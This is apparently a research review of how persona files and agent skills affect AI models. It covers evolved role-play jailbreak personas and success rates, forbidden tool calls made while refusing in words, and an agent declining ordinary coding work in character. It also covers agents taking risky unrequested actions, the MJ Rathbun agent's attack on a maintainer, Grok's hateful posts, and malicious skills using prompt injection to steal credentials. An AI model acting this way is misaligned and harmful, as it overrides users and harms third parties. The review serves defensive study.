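On the first set of requests, the persona alone almost eliminated refusals but hardly increased harmful answers. Instead of refusing, the models mostly changed the subject. When asked for a lesson in identity theft, for example, the model made a few jokes and offered advice on protecting one's identity. The evolved personas tended to be whimsical and self-mocking rather than villainous. Among those evolved on GPT-4o, the number with self-deprecating humour rose from 3 to 30 out of 35. On these requests, the persona changed little more than the models' voice. On a second set of requests, harmful answers rose somewhat more, by six to eight percentage points.

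When the team selected for harmful answers instead of low refusals, the algorithm produced a charming manipulator who wanted power. This persona raised GPT-4o-mini's rate of harmful answers on the second set from 22.5% to 45.1%, although the model still refused 23.7% of the time. Adding it to the persuasion attack did not increase that attack's success, whereas adding the whimsical persona increased it from 44.1% to 53.3%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the whimsical persona makes the model less likely to refuse, while the attack it is combined with draws out the harmful content.

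Some evidence from inside a model fits this explanation. Refusal and persona appear to be separate mechanisms, with the persona able to block refusal. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), steering Llama toward a compliant persona suppressed its refusals. Removing the persona direction at one late layer restored the refusal rate to 96.8%, close to the normal 97.4%, while removing a random direction left it at 1.6%. So the model hadn't lost the ability to refuse. However, this worked only in a narrow band of layers, and the persona came from steering rather than a prompt.

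Refusal rates alone can make a persona look more dangerous than it is. *PersonaHate* (2026) compared direct requests for hateful content with requests that included one of 100 personas. With personas, refusal rates fell from 96.2% to 29.5% in GPT-4o-mini, from 100% to 79.9% in Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 100% to 87.7% in Claude 3 Haiku. The test detected refusals by phrases such as "I cannot", so it would have missed a model that declined in character. Still, the measured drop was much larger in GPT-4o-mini than in the other two models, even though all three received the same kind of prompt.

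A persona's position in the prompt can also affect how often a model refuses. The most effective of the 35 original characters lowered GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate to 47.5% when placed in the system prompt, 62.7% at the start of the user's message, and 84.8% at the end. If this holds for agents, a character in SOUL.md, which the runtime puts in the system prompt, would have more influence than the same character in a skill that the agent opens later. But position made almost no difference on GPT-4o, and the study did not test personas that a model encounters by reading a file.

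### Over a hundred rounds of conversation

Most of these experiments look at a single answer, while an agent may work under the same persona for hours. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) studied conversations of more than 100 rounds. They had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. In some conversations the user interviewed the character about its life and opinions, and in others the user made ordinary requests, such as for recipes or travel plans. The researchers cut each conversation at several points and inserted test questions, including a set of 450 harmful requests and harmless ones that sound similar, such as how to kill a Python script.

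At the start, the models with personas refused fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones than the same models without personas. The personas therefore made the models worse at telling the two kinds of request apart, rather than simply more permissive.

Some of the extra compliance was less serious than it seems, because the judge counted only explicit refusals as refusals. One model, playing the hapless office manager Michael Scott, took a question about sniping at a politician to be about exposing the politician's failings, and its reply counted as compliance. In other cases the models really did comply. For example, Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, began to explain how to cause pain.

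As the conversations went on, the models refused more harmful requests, until they refused nearly as many as they did without a persona. They refused more harmless requests in the interviews but fewer in the conversations about ordinary tasks. The models also drifted out of character, and did so faster in the task conversations. By the final round, the number of word patterns that distinguished a persona's answers from the model's normal ones had fallen by 41%. Larger models stayed in character better, though not completely. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the persona description has less influence as the conversation gets longer.

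An agent working on a cloud bill fills its context with command output and price lists, so its founder persona might fade in the same way. This would protect users only partly, because each new session loads the persona file again, and a skill the agent has just opened has had no time to fade. The agent could also do lasting damage, such as deleting backups, before the persona fades.

### Role-play against current frontier models

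In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful. One group of attacks, which used six fixed templates including DAN-style role-play and simple ciphers, succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5. Franco doesn't give a separate rate for role-play, but even if all 80 successes on Opus 4.8 had come from the role-play template, its success rate would be only about 1%.

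Attacks that adapt the wording to the request succeeded more often. In the persuasion attack, another model rewrites each request once, using techniques such as appeals to authority, hypothetical cases and role-play. This attack succeeded in 3.0% of attempts on Opus 4.8, 0.4% on Fable 5 and 7.6% on the newer Fable 5.1. Franco used a different attacking model against Fable 5.1, so the size of the increase from Fable 5 is uncertain. Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable to plausible professional settings, such as a novelist writing a violent scene or a compliance team modelling fraud. These settings invent an identity for the user, and the model can remain an assistant throughout.

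Other 2026 work also suggests that playing a character alone no longer jailbreaks the best-defended models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) looked for universal jailbreaks, which work more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. It found none for the most recent Claude and GPT models it tested, though two other models were susceptible. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) collected 28 jailbreaks, mostly from experienced testers. Nineteen relied on ciphers, and role-play was one of several techniques among the other nine.

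### From jailbreaks to extensions

In a role-play jailbreak, the user supplies the persona and gets the forbidden answer they wanted, so the model overrides the developer's wishes but not the user's. When the shop's agent deletes the backups, the persona comes from a third party, and the agent overrides the user's wishes.

The new models' resistance to role-play is therefore less reassuring than it looks. Developers train models to refuse certain kinds of content, such as instructions for making weapons, and deleting a two-year-old backup doesn't fall into any of them. Whether that command is right depends on whether the owner has approved it, so a model could reject every version of DAN without the founder skill triggering a refusal.

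For the same reason, a successful jailbreak is weak evidence that an agent will disobey its user. GPT-4 gave harmful answers 42% of the time when nothing the user had said opposed them. In the shop, the owner has told the agent to ask first. This instruction conflicts with the persona and could make overrides much rarer than jailbreaks were in 2023. On the other hand, developers train models heavily to refuse well-known harms, while the owner's rule may be one sentence near the beginning of a long context.

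The published rates also come from personas selected for their effect. Zhang and colleagues generated about 400 new descriptions for each model and kept the best. A hostile author could do the same, but an honest or careless one is more likely to write something like the 35 characters the researchers started from. With the strongest of those 35, GPT-4o still refused 93.7% of the first set of requests, although GPT-4o-mini's refusals fell by half.

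Some findings from role-play jailbreaks do carry over to agents. A persona fills in what a request leaves open, as it did with the harmless questions in the persona modulation study, and the effects differ between models. The gap between refusing and withholding harmful content is also relevant, because an agent's actions can similarly differ from what it says.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested whether six models could be led to make forbidden tool calls, mostly ones that read protected data. The models had simulated tools for jobs such as managing cloud infrastructure or patient records, and two of the seven scenarios for each job used a persona that ignores restrictions. With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden call in 80% of cases, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. Much of this difference came from Claude not using the tools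 at all. When it did use one, it stayed within the rules only 24% of the time. All six models sometimes refused in words while making the forbidden call.

The user was still the adversary in these tests, and Cartagena and Teixeira don't report the persona scenarios separately, so the results can't show how much the persona contributed. In one transcript, though, Claude recognised the persona as an attempt at manipulation and decided not to play it, but still requested four production credentials, reasoning that the access controls would stop anything improper. An agent that declines to be the ruthless founder could use the same reasoning to run the command that deletes the backups.

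## Do ordinary personas change how an agent works and chooses?

Personas with no hostile content can change how a model sounds, how fully it does a task and which options it picks. The effect depends heavily on the model, the task and the wording of the persona. In one study, a librarian persona made a leading model decline to write code. In another, files about famous AI researchers did not measurably change how many problems an agent found in engineering work.

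### The librarian persona

*The Librarian Who Refused to Code* tested three personas, each described in a several-paragraph biography in the system prompt. Maya is a senior engineer who likes structure, Ron is a startup engineer who likes to keep things minimal, and Linnea is a research librarian. A neutral prompt was the baseline. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each attempted twelve programming tasks five times under each of the four prompts, for 480 answers in all. The tasks were to restructure tangled code, fix a bug or write new code. Every request ended by asking for a complete block of code, and automated tests measured the share of cases the code handled correctly.

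| Persona | Opus 4.8, correctness | Opus 4.8, length in characters | GPT-5.5, correctness | GPT-5.5, length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 3,472 | 0.97 | 1,569 |
| Maya | 0.87 | 4,026 | 0.96 | 1,516 |
| Ron | 0.90 | 2,427 | 0.96 | 1,180 |
| Linnea | 0.67 | 2,794 | 0.95 | 1,429 |

As Linnea, Opus included an in-character disclaimer in 55 of its 60 answers, usually saying that it was a librarian and not a software developer. Twelve answers contained no code and therefore scored zero, which accounts for roughly three quarters of the fall in correctness. In one of them, Opus offered to find the user three books and a database tutorial instead. GPT-5.5 received the same biography but wrote no disclaimers and never declined to code.

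Linnea's biography doesn't mention code or how she handles requests outside her field, so Opus must have inferred from her profession that she wouldn't program. This fits the character-selection explanation better than the vague-instruction one, because the user had explicitly asked for code. The evidence from Ron is weaker, because his biography mentions that his code is usually shorter than his teammates', and the models may have followed that as a hint about style.

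The researchers fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, and they included Linnea as a control to check whether an irrelevant biography of similar length would change anything. The drop in Opus's correctness and the personas' different effects on the length of the two models' answers both come from planned comparisons. The counts of disclaimers and missing code are exploratory, since the researchers defined them after reading the answers. It is also less certain that the personas affected correctness differently in the two models. That difference was highly significant in the planned analysis, but not significant in a later one that allowed for differences between the twelve tasks (p = 0.116).

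No persona improved correctness, though both models scored so high without one that they had little room to improve. Each answer was also a single reply to one request, without tools. An agent working over many steps might state its disclaimer and then do the job anyway, or hand back half-finished work. A refusal is easy to notice, but if the shop's agent quietly skipped part of the cloud bill, the owner might never find out.

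### Files about real experts

In *MIMEO*, Kassis (2026) tested something much closer to a persona skill. The MIMEO tool takes a person's name, searches for their essays, talks and interviews, groups the recurring ideas and writes them up as a file for an agent. It also checks each quotation against the saved source text, and it rejected 13% of quotations in eight logged runs. When Kassis turned this check off, two of the 36 quotations in the finished files were made up and attributed to living people.

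A file like this could give an agent knowledge, make it recognisable as the expert, or transfer the expert's judgment. Kassis tested these effects separately, using the coding agent Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 and files on four prominent AI researchers (Andrej Karpathy, Richard Sutton, Kaiming He and Jeff Dean). Kassis gave the agent no persona, a one-line persona, a profile that another model had written from memory, or the MIMEO file.

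The clearest benefit was knowledge. With the MIMEO file, the agent answered all 20 questions about obscure statements by the experts, but it answered at most 10 without access to the sources. The perfect score was almost guaranteed, because Kassis wrote the questions from the same material as the files. With a simple keyword search over the same sources, the agent answered 15 to 17.

With no persona or with the MIMEO file, the agent never misstated the expert's position on the 20 obscure questions. With the one-line persona, it did so on one to three of them, depending on the grader, and with the from-memory profile on three or four. For example, Karpathy had said that people can delegate thinking, but with both of these personas the agent answered that they can't. The numbers are small, but all four graders found the same pattern. A persona without sources apparently made the agent more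 willing to answer when it didn't know.

Kassis tested how recognisable the personas were by showing judge models an answer and the four names in random order, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. On six open questions, such as what advice to give a PhD student, the judges picked the correct expert 63% to 96% of the time, depending on the judge and the kind of persona. The MIMEO files were no easier to recognise than the profiles written from memory. When asked which of two answers sounded more like the expert, two of the four judges preferred answers based on a model's stereotype of the person, and the other two showed no preference.

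Kassis then asked the same open questions with about 7,000 characters of relevant evidence attached. Recognition fell by 18 to 23 percentage points, and every judge recorded a drop for every kind of persona. On engineering tasks, which came with their own material, judges recognised the MIMEO expert 25% to 31% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. The judges also had to read the attached material, which may explain part of the drop. Still, an agent working on a cloud bill might show little of the founder's voice, even right after it opens the skill.

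The tests of judgment were inconclusive because the agent did so well without a persona that it had almost no room to improve (a *ceiling effect*). It found 94% to 97% of the problems planted in four engineering tasks, whichever persona it had. It also scored 94% to 100% in every condition on 16 new scenarios that called for applying the experts' principles. In one scenario, the right choice was to redesign a failing 100-layer network rather than keep tuning it, which the model already treated as good practice. The engineering results do rule out a loss of ten points on these tasks, so the files probably did not cause the agent to miss many more problems.

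Kassis recommends testing decisions where the expert's known view differs from the model's default. The Musk skill's advice to start by deleting things would be a good one to test, because a cautious assistant probably wouldn't start there.

In these tests the file was in the agent's context from the start. Kassis also installed the files as skills, which the agent had to choose to open. It opened them in only 5 of 16 runs: three of the four with the Karpathy skill, one each with Dean and He, and none with Sutton. A summary of Sutton's research interests may not look relevant to a code review. An agent asked about a cloud bill would probably open the founder skill more often.

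### Attitudes to risk

Neither study gave the agent much opportunity to do harm. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Self*, tested whether agents take harmful actions that nobody has asked for. They built their scenarios in stages, mostly with the help of language models:

1. They chose five motives, such as avoiding oversight or saving effort, and five kinds of risky action, such as deception or leaking private data.
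2. For each of the 25 combinations, they generated 100 outlines. Each had a role for the agent, a problem to solve, some fact that might tempt it, one harmless solution and one risky one.
3. They added background, message logs and working tools.
4. They removed near-duplicates, along with scenarios that were implausible or contained openly harmful instructions. This left 1,396 of the original 2,500.

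In one example, an agent summarises patient records at an overwhelmed hospital, where staff are waiting for the next summary. The agent has a tool that could send the records to an outside service, but no one suggests using it.

The agent could make up to ten tool calls, after which a judge model read the whole run. The *induced rate* is the share of scenarios in which the agent took the risky action, either through a tool or in its final message. The *considered rate* also includes scenarios in which the agent considered the action in its written reasoning but didn't take it. Across 21 models, the induced rate averaged 20.9% and the considered rate averaged 24.8%. Saving effort was the motive that most often led to a risky action.

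Chen and colleagues tested personas on one model, GPT-4.1, using 400 of the scenarios. They wrote four pairs of short personas with opposite traits, none of them malicious.

| Persona | Induced rate | Considered rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.00% | 23.00% |
| Risk-tolerant | 25.75% | 28.75% |
| Risk-averse | 17.00% | 20.75% |
| Self-first | 21.75% | 23.75% |
| Public-first | 17.00% | 19.25% |
| Short-term oriented | 20.00% | 22.75% |
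| Long-term oriented | 17.25% | 20.25% |
| Flexible | 19.50% | 22.50% |
| Meticulous | 19.25% | 22.00% |

The risk-tolerant and risk-averse personas differed by 8.75 points, or 35 of the 400 scenarios. If we treat the runs as independent, this is about three standard errors, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. No other pair differed by as much as two standard errors. The gap in the considered rate was almost as large, at 8 points, so the personas mostly affected whether the agent considered the risky action at all. Once it had, it usually went ahead under either persona.

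These personas mix character with instruction. The risk-tolerant one tells the agent to act swiftly when the potential rewards outweigh "predictable safety", a decision rule that would probably have some effect without any character attached. The judge recorded only whether the agent took the risky action, not whether anyone had forbidden it. The result is therefore evidence of a priority shift, but any overrides of a prohibition among the 400 runs can't be identified.

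Asking a model what it would do could make the problem look smaller than it is. When Chen and colleagues described both solutions to GPT-4.1 and asked it to choose, it picked the risky one 13.5% of the time, but 20% of the time when it had to act in the full scenario. A shop owner who asks the agent whether it would ever delete a backup without permission may get a more reassuring answer than its behaviour justifies.

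### Character with and without rules

Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Consistent but Biased*, separated a persona's character from its rules. They simulated a spine surgery department in which seven agents discussed 20 published cases of spinal cord compression in the neck. They generated the reports on each case once, reused them word for word, and changed only the prompts of the chair, who made the decision, and the chair's deputy.

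The chair had either no persona or a consultative, autocratic or avoidant one. Bai and colleagues wrote two versions of each persona. One gave rules of conduct, such as rejecting objections briskly. The other described only traits, such as self-esteem that depends on being right, and didn't mention surgery, tests or how to run the meeting. The table shows how often the chair decided to operate immediately.

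| Chair | Persona written as rules | Persona written as traits |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 57% | 57% |
| Consultative | 52% | 40% |
| Autocratic | 93% | 77.5% |
| Avoidant | 2% | 15% |

The autocratic and avoidant personas had large effects, while the consultative results could be due to chance. In nearly every run the chair still intended surgery eventually, so the personas mainly changed whether it ordered more tests first. Under the rules, the autocratic chair ordered 0.7 tests per run and the avoidant chair 5.1, compared with 2.8 without a persona. Both effects stayed in the same direction when the researchers reworded the rules and when they used another company's model for the chair and deputy. Since the chair's and deputy's prompts changed together, the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the chair alone.

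When the personas described only character traits, the autocratic one kept 57% of its effect and the avoidant one kept 76%. A description of someone's character can therefore change an important decision even if it says nothing about how to decide. This is a clear example of a priority shift, because the medical evidence was the same and the persona changed how the chair weighed speed against certainty.

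But some behaviour appeared only when the prompt included rules. With rules, the autocratic chair left 72% of the warning signs in a case unaddressed and often made no backup plan. With traits alone, it left 50% unaddressed, the same as a chair with no persona, and always had a backup plan. The avoidant chair involved the family in the decision in 78% of runs with rules, but in only 7.5% with traits alone. Bai and colleagues suggest that training may suppress conduct that breaks professional norms unless the prompt includes explicit instructions for it, though they didn't test this. If the same is true of agents with tools, a skill with the rule "never ask permission" is more dangerous than one that only describes the founder as ruthless.

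Explicit rules didn't always work either. The avoidant chair was supposed to prefer treatment without surgery under its rules, but it chose this in only 3% of runs. It nearly always ordered more tests instead.

The personas also made the chair look more reliable. Without a persona, three runs on the same case led to the same decision for half of the cases. With the autocratic and avoidant rules, this rose to 85% and 90%. But chance alone would have produced agreement of 81% and 86%, because the chair almost always made the same decision under these rules, whatever the case.

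One patient was a 75-year-old man whose difficulty walking might have come from his neck or from excess fluid in the brain. The chair with no persona reached three different decisions in three runs. The autocratic chair chose neck surgery every time and never mentioned the fluid. The man's real doctors had performed that operation, but his walking kept getting worse and he later needed a shunt to drain the fluid. So if a shop owner runs a founder skill three times and gets the same plan each time, that is little evidence that the plan is good.

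### The story around the task

Bai and colleagues cite an experiment in which the framing of a task mattered much more than the persona. Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, built three investigation games that differed only in their story, which was a disease outbreak, a fault in a company's computers, or a diamond theft in a mansion. Each game had four stages and let the agent read documents, talk to people, run tests or move around. Three models played the games with ten personas based on learning styles, such as "methodical" or "social", in 1,890 sessions overall.

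The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation as the persona did in how often agents read, talked and tested. Agents read most in the computer game, talked most in the medical one and tested most in the crime one, much as people do in typical stories of each kind. In the medical game, though, more talking went with less success in two of the three models.

This is compatible with the large effects of the chair's persona. Bai and colleagues compared personas within a single kind of task, and Wang and colleagues also found large differences between personas within a game. The ratio also depends on the stories and personas chosen. "Learns through conversation" is a milder description than an order to reject objections, and more extreme personas would probably have explained more of the variation. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are also well behind current ones.

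The effects of a persona mostly didn't carry over from one game to another. A classifier trained to recognise the ten personas from their behaviour in one game was right 10.4% of the time in another, where guessing would be right 10% of the time. Personas carried over better if their wording matched an available action. The social persona, for example, preferred "conversation" and "discussion". When Wang and colleagues replaced these words with abstract phrases such as "dialogic sense-making", the correlation between the persona's behaviour in different games fell from 0.22 to 0.01.

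A trial on one kind of work may therefore reveal little about how a persona skill will behave on another. A founder skill that gives sensible advice about a product plan could still act recklessly in a cloud account. These results also suggest that the instruction "start by deleting" is more likely to carry over than "think boldly", because deleting is a concrete action the agent can take in both settings.

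The story still had an effect even when the agent had explicit orders. When Wang and colleagues told the agent to make at least 60% of its actions one type, the share usually rose, but it still varied between games about as much as before. So it might matter whether the shop's owner describes the job as cutting waste or as keeping the business safe at a lower cost.

### Drift over long tasks

A persona could also pull an agent away from its assigned goal gradually, over many steps. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, studied this kind of drift without personas. In a simulated stock market, the system prompt told the agent to maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders urged it to reduce emissions. They measured the agent's drift at each step as

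drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M) / T

where A is the money invested according to the assigned goal, M is the money invested according to the competing goal, and T is the total budget. An agent that follows its instructions completely scores 0, and one that has switched completely to the other goal scores 1.

Over 30 steps, the recent models showed almost no drift, and only the older GPT-4o-mini drifted. But when recent models took over from GPT-4o-mini partway through and could see what it had done, several continued its drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Other models seemed to identify the right goal but failed to pursue it fully.

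In another test, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps and let the same model continue. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. Claude usually adopted it with extended reasoning turned on. Results in a simulated emergency room differed from those in the stock market, so it is unclear how far the findings generalise.

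These experiments suggest one way a persona could keep influencing an agent after its text is removed. If the shop's agent works under the founder skill for an hour and the owner then removes the skill, the record of what the agent did as the founder is still in its context, and it may keep acting the same way. Menon and colleagues didn't test this, but their results make it plausible for some models.

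The assistant's own character can drift as well. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations on long coding sessions and found that many drifted from their usual assistant persona, mainly in their tone and how they described themselves. Agents often summarise their context when it gets too long, but this didn't reliably reverse the drift. Lu and colleagues had found that models stayed close to the assistant persona when coding, but in much shorter conversations. The models in *ContextEcho* continued sessions that another model had produced, so they might drift less, or differently, in their own sessions.

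### Which grades have evidence?

| Grade | Evidence from ordinary personas | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Voice change | Strong: judges recognised every kind of expert persona on open questions | The voice faded when the agent had task material to work with |
| Willingness change | Moderate: Opus often hedged or declined to code as a librarian | One persona, one of two models, and single replies |
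| Priority shift | Moderate: personas changed when a simulated chair operated and how often GPT-4.1 took risky actions | Simulated settings, and some personas contained decision rules |
| Override | Very little: no experiment isolated it | The personas didn't compete with an explicit prohibition from the user |

The librarian persona comes closest to an override, since the user asked for code and sometimes got none. But Opus failed to do a task, whereas an agent that deletes the shop's backups without asking has broken an instruction to ask first. The personas that changed priorities did so mostly where the agent had discretion, such as over whether to order another test before surgery. An explicit instruction from the owner removes much of that discretion, and we can't tell from these experiments how often an agent with a founder persona would ignore it.

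## What has happened with persona files and skills in real use?

The best-documented case of a persona file preceding harm is MJ Rathbun, an agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer in February 2026. The file came from the agent's operator, and perhaps partly from the agent itself. There is no sign that a hostile third party supplied it. Malicious skills are common in the marketplaces, but they mostly steal passwords and install malware. None of the campaigns described in the main reports from security firms relied on a persona.

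### The MJ Rathbun case

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used Python plotting library. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from MJ Rathbun, an OpenClaw agent with its own GitHub account and blog. The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him personally. Shambaugh described the incident in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, and believes the agent was trying to shame him into accepting the code. The agent later posted an apology but left the attack online.

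The operator came forward anonymously about six days later and called the project a social experiment. They had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, schedule its own work and blog about it often. They switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. Their messages to the agent were short. When it reported a comment on its code, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

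The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. In one sentence of the statement, the operator wrote that they *did* tell the agent what to say, but the context suggests they left out a "not". After the agent reported negative reactions, the operator told it to be more professional. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology to Shambaugh ("If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize"). Neither account explains why the operator left the agent running for six days after the attack.

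The operator also published the agent's persona file, SOUL.md. It begins "You're not a chatbot. You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" It tells the agent to have strong opinions, to support free speech, and not to stand down when it is right or let "humans or AI" bully it. It also tells the agent to be brief, use humour and swear when it fits. The section on limits reads, in full, "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game."

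Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file is. It contains no jailbreak and no instruction to be malicious. But it lacks an instruction in OpenClaw's starter template to be careful with anything public and to ask before acting externally when in doubt. An agent that followed this instruction would probably have shown the operator the post first, though an operator who kept replying "dont ask me" might not have read it.

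If the operator's account is true, the agent had permission to respond as it liked and no principal had told it to leave maintainers alone, so the attack wasn't an override, though it arguably broke the file's own rule against being an asshole. The case therefore can't show whether a persona would override an explicit instruction like the shop owner's.

### Autonomous, directed or human?

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human posed as an agent.

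Some of the evidence for autonomy comes from the agent's public activity on GitHub. According to an earlier post on The Shamblog, the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the attack appeared eight hours into that period. The agent researched and wrote long posts faster than a person could have by hand. Its posts had the usual marks of AI writing and straight apostrophes, while the operator's statement had spelling mistakes, a more wandering style and curly apostrophes.

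This is strong evidence against a human posing as an agent. It is weaker evidence that no operator gave the order, because an agent that runs for 59 hours could still have received a one-line message in the eighth hour. Shambaugh had no logs beyond the GitHub activity, and he acknowledged that the operator could have sent messages throughout. The operator is anonymous, has a reason to play down their part, and could have invented the persona file. But they had little reason to expect the post to attract much attention, and the agent attacked nobody else, which would be odd if the operator were trying to cause trouble.

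One reader of Shambaugh's blog was sceptical because the attack differed so much in tone from the agent's other posts. The reader suggested that the operator was role-playing through the agent, took the rejection personally and prompted the reply. That would be a version of the second explanation, and the persona file would have had much less influence on what happened.

### Did the agent write its own persona?

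Shambaugh splits the 75% into two possibilities without giving odds for each. Either the operator wrote a combative file, or the agent gradually made its own file more combative. The second could happen without a malfunction, because OpenClaw's template invites the agent to update SOUL.md. The operator said they didn't know when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had appeared or changed. Early on, the agent had also spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could have picked up ideas there.

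The text itself gives mixed evidence. The free-speech line contains the misspelling "1st ammendment", which looks like a human error, although the operator couldn't date that line. Many other lines read like AI writing, which Shambaugh counts as evidence that the agent edited the file itself. But the rules about brevity, swearing and never opening with "Great question" closely match the rewriting prompt in OpenClaw's personality guide, which is another likely source. Someone may have pasted that prompt into a chat with the agent. The prompt also calls for removing rules that sound corporate, which could explain how the rule about asking before external actions was lost.

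Shambaugh thinks the operator probably added several lines, the agent made some edits, and nobody watched closely. Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh had asked to see the file's history. The operator published only one version, which isn't enough to establish who wrote each line. Dated versions could show when each line appeared, and comparing them with the agent's session logs could show who added it.

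### How much can one case show?

Shambaugh's 75% is his estimate that the agent acted autonomously, not that the persona caused the attack. The agent might also have attacked him with the default file, since it had a blog, an instruction to post often and an operator who didn't want to be consulted. It is also unclear which model wrote the post. Measuring the persona's contribution would take a comparison like the one for the shop's agent, with the same rejection run many times using the published file, the default file, and the published file with the "God" line removed but the rules kept.

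The case also can't show how often agents with similar files behave this way. It became known because it went viral, and nobody can say how many such agents accepted a rejection politely. The laboratory experiments left open whether a careless persona file can contribute to harm outside a simulation without any jailbreak or hostile author. The case makes this plausible, though how plausible depends mostly on whether one believes the operator.

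Shambaugh thinks the agent's exact degree of autonomy matters less, because the attack shows that personal harassment is now easy to produce and hard to trace. That view is reasonable for someone deciding how to protect maintainers. But the degree of autonomy matters a lot to anyone deciding whether to install a persona, because if the operator ordered the attack, the agent was doing what its principal asked.

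### Grok and the instructions about tone

In July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, published antisemitic posts, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". On 12 July, xAI posted on Grok's account, blaming an update that had been active for 16 hours in the code that supplied the bot with instructions. It said the underlying language model was not at fault.

xAI said that it had tested the instructions to find which lines were responsible, and it named three. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply. The third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to ignore its core values in some circumstances in order to be engaging, and to reinforce hateful views that users had already expressed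 in the same thread.

On this account, a few lines mostly about manner changed what the bot would say. The second line may have been the most dangerous, because it specified no character and let earlier posters set the tone. In a thread full of extremists, Grok adopted their tone. A persona skill with the instruction "match the energy of the room" could have the same weakness, even if its author had only pleasant conversations in mind.

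The causal evidence is better than in the Rathbun case because xAI could run the bot with and without each line. But xAI described the result without publishing the tests, and it had an interest in blaming a few lines of text instead of its model. Because the lines came from xAI, which developed the model and operated the bot, Grok was following one of its principals. The incident therefore shows that instructions about tone can weaken a model's trained values, but not that a third party's text can override a principal's instructions.

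### How common are malicious skills?

Rathbun and Grok are known because they made the news. Surveys of skill marketplaces give a broader picture, but their estimates of the share of skills that are malicious range from about 0.3% to 17%. The highest estimate comes from the security firm Bitdefender, which examined OpenClaw skills in the first weeks after the platform's release, according to Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks. The lowest comes from ESET's much larger survey, described in Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026).

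The surveys don't all measure the same thing. At the security firm Snyk, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report*, scanned skills automatically and confirmed malicious ones by hand, but didn't have time to check every skill the scanner had flagged. Unit 42's *Trust No Skill* compared each skill's declared behavior with what its code and instructions would do, then used a classifier to judge whether any mismatch looked hostile. Scout's *34 Malicious Skills and What They're Actually Doing* (2026) is a pseudonymous audit and the weakest of these sources, but its rate is close to Snyk's.

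| Survey | Skills examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | 76 confirmed malicious by hand (1.9%) |
| Scout | 2,554 | 34 judged malicious (1.3%) |
| Unit 42 | 49,943 | 2,490 flagged for multi-step attack patterns (5.0%) |
| ESET, reported by Expert Insights | About 900,000 | More than 3,000 judged malicious (about 0.3%) |

Some published headlines are much more alarming than the findings. The title of Snyk (2026), the company's summary of its study, refers to 1,467 malicious payloads, but that figure counts skills with any kind of security flaw, including careless ones such as a password left in the text. Unit 42 found some mismatch between declaration and behaviour in 80% of skills, but it attributed 81.1% of the mismatches it classified to developer oversight. These firms also sell protection against these threats.

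A few prolific attackers can also greatly change the percentages. VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, had analysed just over 3,000 skills and found 314 malicious ones from a single publisher, according to the February 2026 series that includes its *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026). Snyk counted copies of a skill separately if they appeared under different names or authors. The percentages therefore describe what attackers have uploaded, and are weak evidence of how many attackers there are or how many people they have harmed.

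### What malicious skills do

Most of the malicious skills are fairly conventional malware packaged with instructions for an agent. All 76 of Snyk's confirmed cases contained malicious code, and 91% also used prompt injection. The setup instructions typically lead the agent to download a harmful program or send private data to the attacker. Of the mismatches Unit 42 classified as hostile, 60% involved data theft and espionage, while financial, destructive and social-engineering attacks together made up less than 1%.

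Malicious skills mostly use ordinary disguises. Koi documented a campaign called ClawHavoc, in which attackers used misspelled versions of ClawHub's name and supposed cryptocurrency tools to spread a program that steals passwords and wallets. The most prolific publisher that VirusTotal identified offered finance trackers and social media analysis.

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a campaign that shows how little such attacks depend on an agent's self-image. The attacker copied the skills of a real AI tool called Paperclip and published them under a similar name. The copies appeared on the marketplace skills.sh on 5 July 2026 in their original, harmless form. Six days later, once the skills had some installs, the attacker added a malicious setup guide. The main skill files still described ordinary tasks, and an agent would open the guide only when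 it needed to install or start Paperclip. The guide then led it to run a program that searched more than 100 locations for passwords and access keys.

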